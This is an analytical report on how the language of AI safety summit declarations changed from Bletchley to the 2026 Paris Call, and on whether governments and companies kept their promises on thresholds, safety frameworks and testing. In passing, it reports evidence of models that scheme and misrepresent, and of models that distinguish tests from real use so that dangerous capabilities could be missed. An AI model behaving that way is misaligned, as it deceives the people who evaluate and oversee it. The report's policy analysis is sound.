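**Comparing different levels of government.** Seoul produced a leaders' text and a ministers' text, and only the ministers' text mentions "severe" risks. The language therefore appears to soften if the Bletchley Declaration is compared with the leaders' Seoul Declaration, but not if it is compared with the ministers' statement. Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, valued the leaders' text for raising the ministerial-level agreement reached at Bletchley to summit level. If Bletchley's agreement was ministerial, the Seoul ministers' statement is the closer match, even though the leaders' text has the higher rank. Bletchley also had a separate session for leaders with its own chair's statement, which the leaders at Seoul acknowledged in the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International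 Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

Raw counts can mislead when texts differ in length. "Risk" appears 22 times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement and five times in the Call for Control, but the Call is about a seventh as long, so its rate is higher. Rates can also mislead in very short texts, where one word makes a large difference. Deleting a single "risk" from the Call would lower its rate from 20.8 to 16.7, close to Bletchley's.

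A synonym can be mistaken for a retreat. "Loss of control" appears in only one of the six texts, although the Bletchley and Seoul governments had described much the same danger in other words. Name changes pose the same problem. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025), Kraus, a writer on AI policy, recounts that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit. A word count would record one fewer "safety", but the new name alone doesn't show whether the institute's work changed. Kraus concedes that this could be mostly rebranding, but he also notes that the institute said it would no longer focus on bias, which was a real change in its work.

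Word counts can mislead when they include a word used in the wrong sense. One of the 20 uses of "safety" at Seoul is in "social safety nets". A mention of "risk" can even be the opposite of a warning. In their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, the G7 leaders worried about "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which is partly the risk of having too little AI. Kraus also quotes a NATO summary from the same year that calls for accepting some procedural risks as "an inherent part of innovation".

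Bletchley is the natural baseline because it was the first summit, but it came at an unusually cautious moment. Kraus traces the G7's statements on AI back to a 1982 address by French president François Mitterrand. The G7 returned to the subject in 2016 and was mostly enthusiastic for several years. It became much more cautious after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then turned back to prosperity in 2025. If the baseline is 2018 instead of 2023, the language of 2025 looks like a return to normal.

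### Analysts who welcomed the change

Some analysts accept that the language changed but deny that this was a loss. Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, argued on eTrade for all, a UN-linked digital trade site, that Paris was "not a step back but a leap forward". He thought the summit had moved the discussion from speculative, long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. He also read the choice of the word "statement" over "declaration" as a deliberate reduction in ambition.

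The last point is weak, since the most detailed text of the series, from the Seoul ministers, is also called a statement. His claim that the Paris Statement "reinforces short-term risks, including jobs and consumer protection" also does not fit the wording well. The participants used the word "risks" only about information integrity. They wrote of AI's "impacts" on the job market and included consumer protection in a list of questions for reflection. His point about market concentration is better supported, since they promised to avoid it.

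CADE's summary of his argument, *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good*, exaggerates the contrast. It says that Bletchley and Seoul "prioritised safety regulations", but governments adopted no regulations at either summit.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), his interviewer asked whether the turn away from frontier risks in Paris had diluted the safety agenda or corrected it. He called the turn "a predictable and reasonable direction". In his account, Bletchley put AI on the international agenda, Seoul brought in the companies, and it was then natural to ask what people could do with the technology. According to the interview notes, he also saw the New Delhi discussions of crop yields and public services as necessary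 for a safety agenda that the rest of the world could join.

Yet Cuéllar also thought governments were not taking loss of control seriously enough, and he cited early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent. His two views are compatible, because a summit can widen its audience and still neglect a danger. But if the danger was growing, widening the subject is a poor reason to omit it.

### Why the language changed

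Ministers at Seoul did not repeat the word "catastrophic". Governments then wrote almost nothing about frontier risks in Paris and New Delhi, and smaller groups returned to those risks in autumn 2026. The table shows how well the main explanations fit each of these three changes.

| Explanation | No "catastrophic" at Seoul | Little on risk in Paris and New Delhi | Return of risk in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
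| The host's priorities | Poor fit, since Britain co-hosted | Good fit | Fits if France's priorities changed |
| Number and variety of parties | Poor fit, with 28 parties after 29 | Good fit | Good fit |
| Change of US administration | No fit, since it came later | Fits the timing | Fits only because the US was not a party |
| A move to technical vocabulary | Good fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Incidents | No fit | Weak fit | Good fit |

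#### The host's priorities

Velasco and colleagues count the summit series' ability to meet regularly "without a formal framework" among its strengths, but the lack of a framework also lets each host change the topic. CSIS saw the change already in the name, which went from "safety" summit to "action" summit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), trust, safety and security made up one of five workstreams in Paris. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safety. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers of the New Delhi summit, said beforehand that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" (quoted in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*).

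Inferring the host's priorities from the text and then using them to explain the text would be circular. Evidence of those priorities from before the event avoids this problem, and it exists for both France and India. Kraus dates France's change of direction to 2023. In the same autumn as Bletchley, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, 18 months after proposing to extend the EU's AI Act to such models. By then France had a company to protect, the start-up Mistral, which had raised €105 million in June. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

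But the host's identity cannot fully explain the difference, because France hosted both Paris meetings under the same president and the texts scored 0 and 4. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Macron was warning of "real risks" to security. His priorities or the people he needed to satisfy must have changed.

#### The number and variety of parties

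The four texts with fewer than 30 original parties score between 3 and 6, while the two with about 60 and 90 score zero. Lucia Velasco, lead author of the study of the summit series, gave Transformer a reason for this difference, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development.

Velasco and her colleagues had proposed splitting the summits into a small group on advanced AI and a broader one on its public uses. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet endorsed the idea in a RUSI commentary after the Paris summit, and suggested that a new forum might be needed if it failed. The calls of autumn 2026 came from small groups outside the summits, much as they had envisaged.

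The effect of the signatories' variety is less clear than the effect of their number. China's presence does not explain the use of "catastrophic", since the word is missing from both the Seoul texts, which China did not join, and the Paris Statement, which it signed, as Ritchie and colleagues note.

The G7 is a useful comparison because its membership did not change. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked AI developers to test for dangers such as models that copy themselves. According to Kraus, the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 prosperity statement. A group can therefore stop writing about these risks without being large or changing its members.

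#### The change of US administration

Kraus thinks the Trump administration's influence is the main cause of the broader turn, which he also sees at NATO and the Munich Security Conference. Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The White House had threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, so other leaders had reason to avoid a dispute with it. The G7's change fits this account well, since the United States is one of only seven members.

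American influence explains the summits less well. France changed direction more than a year before Trump took office, as Kraus acknowledges, and the Paris text already lacked a passage on frontier risks in January 2025. The Trump administration was still in power when other governments wrote about loss of control in autumn 2026. American influence could still explain the difference if it mainly affects texts that the United States might sign. The New Delhi Declaration, which the United States endorsed, is consistent with that.

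#### A move to technical vocabulary

At Seoul, the word "severe" appeared alongside thresholds and descriptions of dangerous capabilities, and the UK government presented the result as a new commitment on severe risks. The Paris Call likewise uses terms such as "model misalignment" and "red-teaming" (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses). In both cases, officials seem to have replaced a general warning with terms that specialists could use.

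Greater precision does not explain the change in Paris and New Delhi, where no technical term replaced the warning. It is also the easiest explanation to abuse, because any missing harm term can be excused as a step towards precision. The explanation is worth accepting only if the reader can point to the more precise words.

#### Incidents

Risk language returned in autumn 2026, after the break-ins of that summer. In a February 2025 commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh had written that a major security incident "may raise the salience of AI risks both nationally and internationally". Because he wrote this before the break-ins, it counts for more than an explanation offered afterwards. In New Delhi, Abhishek Singh applied the same reasoning in reverse, telling Transformer that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

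Norwegian prime minister Støre gave a slightly different reason for the Call for Control. Five days before launching it, he compared AI companies to arms manufacturers. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports his argument that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of development the week before.

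People in the industry had also issued warnings before Bletchley, when there had been no comparable break-in, but such warnings did not always have the same effect. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned shortly before the New Delhi summit that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models, yet the New Delhi declaration mentions no such risks. Incidents may have made later warnings more persuasive, although the September call also had willing hosts and did not have to win over 90 parties.

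#### What six texts cannot separate

Between Seoul and the first Paris summit, the host, the number of parties and the US administration all changed. Between New Delhi and the Call for Control, the hosts and the number of parties changed again, and the break-ins happened. With so few texts, no count or score can show how much each of these factors affected the wording.

Evidence from outside the texts tentatively supports the hosts' choices as the best explanation for the omissions in Paris and New Delhi, because the organisers had explained their priorities beforehand. The hosts also chose to invite many more parties, so it may never be possible to separate the effects of host and group size completely. American pressure probably reinforced the omissions without starting them. Incidents and insiders' warnings are the most convincing explanation for why stronger wording appeared in autumn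 2026, and the small size of the groups made that wording easier to agree on.

The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could help distinguish between these explanations. If it is as large as New Delhi's and its declaration still mentions loss of control or specifies how severe the harm could be, a large number of parties does not prevent such language. If the declaration again omits both, the reason would be harder to identify, because the Swiss hosts, the other governments or Washington could each be responsible.

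## How to check whether the promises were kept

No court will rule on whether governments and companies kept their promises in these declarations, because the promises are political. Anyone can check them against public records, though, and most of the work is bookkeeping:

1. List each promise separately, in the words of the final text.
2. Name its owner, meaning whoever has to act.
3. Write down the deadline, or note that there is none.
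4. Decide what evidence would show that the owner kept the promise, before looking for any.
5. Mark it kept, partly kept, not kept or impossible to check, and date the mark.

Whether a promise was kept depends on its exact wording. After the Seoul summit, the UK government announced in a press release that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers wrote in the AI Seoul Summit statement that they planned to collaborate "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". If they had published a good proposal and then rejected it, they would have done what they wrote but not what the press release announced.

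Here are the marks for the main promises as of early December 2026.

| Promise | Owner | Deadline | Evidence to look for | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | Bletchley governments | None | A regular assessment that the same governments support | Partly kept |
| Advance further reports on AI risk | Seoul ministers | None | New editions | Kept |
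| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul ministers | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | A proposal for governments to consider | Not kept |
| Share testing practice through AI safety institutes | Seoul ministers | None | Joint guidance and shared datasets | Partly kept |
| Publish a safety framework | 16 companies, later 20 | The Paris summit | A public document on severe risks | Partly kept |
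| Set thresholds whose breach people can assess | The same companies | The Paris summit | Measurable limits | Partly kept |
| Explain changes of approach | The same companies | With each change | Published reasons | Partly kept |
| Not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold | The same companies | None | The company's own estimate of the remaining risk | Impossible to check |

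### The threshold proposals due before Paris

Governments had published no joint proposal on thresholds for severe risk when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, though they had done some of the preparation.

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, asked the public for comments on risk thresholds for advanced AI and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October (OECD, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*). It also worked with researchers in Oxford on a survey of experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part, rating their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale.

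The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce, and most thought a company should disclose any breach. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what a company should do after a breach besides report it, all of which a proposal would have had to settle. Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable, since it never asked directly whether they were.

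The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the ministers' deadline. But Karine Perset of the OECD was due to present the survey on 7 February, at an official side event that the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held outside Paris. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentions the Seoul ministers' ambition as background. It scheduled two hours for two panels, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency.

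Some participants thought frontier AI was too new and too general for the precise limits that nuclear and aviation regulators use. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it. Participants noticed that developers were mostly setting thresholds for the same dangers, namely weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The organisers' summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, ends with open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?"

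Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that Paris had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That is a fair description of the Paris Statement but too harsh on the organisers, because the chair of the summit's own safety working group was one of the event's opening speakers. Still, a panel discussion does not amount to a proposal, and governments could also have started from someone else's proposal. *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, had urged them to agree in Paris that international thresholds were necessary and to set interim ones.

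"Not kept" is therefore the right mark, because the product is missing. That doesn't imply bad faith, since the ministers had stated only an ambition to produce it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments did better on their Bletchley promise to build a shared scientific understanding. That summit mandated the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. Shorter updates come out between editions. One of these, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

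The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It says that more than 100 experts contributed and that over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominators it lists include China and every other Bletchley country except the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

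The panel gave only technical feedback, and the text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The promise counts as only partly kept because governments supported a shared review of the evidence but have not jointly accepted its findings.

The writers describe the worst risks in language closer to Seoul's than to Bletchley's. They say in the executive summary that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". To explain their scope, they quote the Bletchley Declaration on the "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI rather than on catastrophic harm. They classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and biological weapons as a malicious use.

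The evidence is more worrying than the language of the declarations. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before, so a laboratory could miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

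Governments made little use of these findings in their declarations. RUSI reported that the organisers of the Paris summit moved discussion of the first edition to a back room. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition praising "dangerous capability thresholds" and commitments that specify in advance what a developer will do if a model reaches one. Later that month India hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration mentions neither thresholds nor risk.

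### The network of institutes

The Seoul ministers had also planned to share testing methods through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco. Its members included the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Kenya, but not China or India. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent.

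A year later the members removed "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the group's "re-focus" reflected its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain would coordinate the network.

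The members kept working under the new name. They met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The document is a step towards the testing guidelines the ministers had in mind. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the institutes also share evaluation datasets, because they could do so privately.

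The new name describes a narrower job. Measurement specialists can tell a minister how reliably a test detects that a model helps novices make a pathogen. Someone else then has to decide how much help is too much, and the missing threshold proposals were supposed to inform that decision.

### How many companies published a framework

The companies' deadline was also the Paris summit. METR compared the published policies a month later, in March 2025, and listed twelve, though xAI's was still a draft. Ten were from the original 16 signatories, and the other two were from Magic and Nvidia, which the UK government had added to the list three days before the summit. METR noted in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which brings the total to at least 14 of the 20 signatories.

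The remaining six signatories appear in neither the list nor the footnote. They are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

A civil-society tracker was stricter because it also judged whether each document did what the company had promised. It found that six of the original 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

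The success rate therefore depends on what the checker counts.

| What counts as success | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met the commitments, according to the tracker | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| On METR's list, all signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| On METR's list, original signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Published any such document, all signatories | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Published any such document, original signatories | 12 of 16 | 75% |

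A journalist could honestly report any of these figures, so a percentage means little without the definition behind it.

The number has barely changed since. In December 2025 METR listed the same twelve companies. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had urged countries not to sign the Paris Statement, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found that Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish "a full safety framework". Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026, so it made new promises when it had apparently not yet kept an old one.

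### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tested for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored the twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

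Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion, so companies could improve a great deal by using practices that already exist. For example, suppose one company scores 50% on audits and nothing on testing, while another does the reverse. If the two criteria have equal weight, each company scores 25% overall, but a company that adopted the first's audit practices and the second's testing practices would score 50%.

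Copying the best practice would raise a company to only 28% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance. Perhaps this is because other industries have shown how to run an audit, but nobody yet knows how to estimate AI risks well.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. This result is directly relevant to the promise made at Seoul to set thresholds clear enough for people to assess whether they have been breached.

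Most of the other low scores do not show that a company broke its word, because SaferAI's standard is stricter than the Seoul commitments. For example, only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, but the Seoul commitments did not require one. Stelling and colleagues caution that scoring involves judgement, that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that what a company writes may differ from what it does. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the standard. Readers can still check each score against the quotations.

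### Changes to the promise not to develop or deploy

The strongest promise at Seoul was that a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its threshold. METR's two comparisons show which companies included conditions for stopping in their frameworks.

| Conditions for stopping | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | xAI added |
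| Development | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | Nvidia added |
| Both | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | None |

The promises became a little more common, but the number of companies with conditions for both development and deployment did not change. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

METR's tables record whether a condition exists, not how firm it is, so a company can weaken its promise without changing these numbers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. The institute asked Anthropic in particular to reverse the change in the third version of its policy. These are the judgements of an advocacy group and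 its panel of seven experts, but they fit an earlier finding by Stelling and colleagues that several companies measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

A condition about competitors can make a promise meaningless. If two rival companies each promise to stop only when the other does, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. The Seoul text contains no exception based on what competitors do.

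The companies reserved the right to change their approaches, and that right covers paragraphs I to VIII of the UK government's announcement, including the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy. A company could therefore argue that this promise was only an approach, and that the company remained bound only by the general aim of managing risks effectively. It would still have to explain the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments "without clear justification", and the lack of clear justification looks like a simpler breach than the weakening itself.

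Other revisions expanded the companies' commitments. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation and to models it uses internally, and Anthropic committed to outside audits. But OpenAI narrowed its main risk categories between METR's two comparisons. It dropped persuasion, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, and replaced a category covering autonomous replication and automated AI research with one for AI self-improvement.

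Outsiders still can't tell whether a company has kept the promise itself. They would have to know how much risk the company thought remained after its safeguards, and companies seldom publish that in a form anyone could compare with a threshold. A model that a company quietly abandons also leaves no public trace. A leak or a lawsuit might reveal a clear breach, but a company that keeps its word can't easily prove it.

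### What outsiders can check in the Paris Call

The Paris Call is less than four weeks old and has no deadlines, so it is too early to mark any of its promises "not kept". Some can be checked sooner than others.

The developers' promise to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" is the easiest to check. A reader can save the documents that each of the nine companies published with its last model before 9 November 2026 and compare them with the documents for its next one. The older documents matter because the companies limited some of their other promises to what is "consistent with existing practices", and checking those promises requires a record of what the practices were. If a company later admits that it left a danger it knew about out of its documents, it has broken the disclosure promise.

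The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. Publishing any would show that they had begun to keep this promise. If they published none, it would be unclear whether they had broken it, because they could reply that all the findings were sensitive.

Shutdown mechanisms are even harder to check, since a company can claim to have one and outsiders cannot inspect it. A regulator could ask for a demonstration. The common framework for evaluating models will be easy to recognise if it appears, but without a deadline the signatories can always say they are working on it.

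Where a promise has no deadline, a checker can choose a review date and announce it in advance. The Geneva summit in 2027 is the obvious choice. If there is still no framework by then, it is fair to report "no result after X months" but not a missed deadline, because the signatories never agreed to the date. Clauses in which policy makers only recognised a need, such as the need for clearer liability laws, do not belong on the list of promises.

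### Whether the declarations made the difference

A kept promise is not proof that the promise mattered, because the owner might have done the same thing anyway.

The evidence of influence is strongest for the International AI Safety Report. Scientists could have reviewed the evidence without a summit, but they could hardly have obtained official nominees from China, India, Britain and more than 20 other countries without governments' help. The network of AI safety institutes is a weaker case. Its founders named the Seoul Statement of Intent as their starting point, but officials routinely cite earlier texts out of courtesy, and several of the institutes already existed and had reasons to cooperate.

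The timing of the companies' frameworks suggests that the Seoul commitments prompted some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before Seoul, the earliest from September 2023, so the commitments can explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks on METR's list. But most of those nine appeared in the nine months before the deadline or within weeks of it, and then the list stopped growing. If frameworks had been spreading only because the idea was popular, a few more companies would probably have published one by December 2025.

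The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Zhipu.ai, which made commitments at Seoul, or at Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not. Signing seems to have made no difference among these three Chinese companies. Elsewhere, the companies that signed may have been the ones already willing to publish a framework.

Law better explains the later revisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own. The institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. These laws might eventually have forced most of these companies to write a framework anyway, in which case the Seoul commitments led them to do so about a year earlier. The fines may also give companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague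 promises to firm ones.

Effects of the summits are hardest to find in what companies do with dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and gave the public a safeguarded successor instead. The Seoul commitments require roughly this, but Anthropic had adopted its own policy eight months before Seoul, so it would probably have done the same without the summit.
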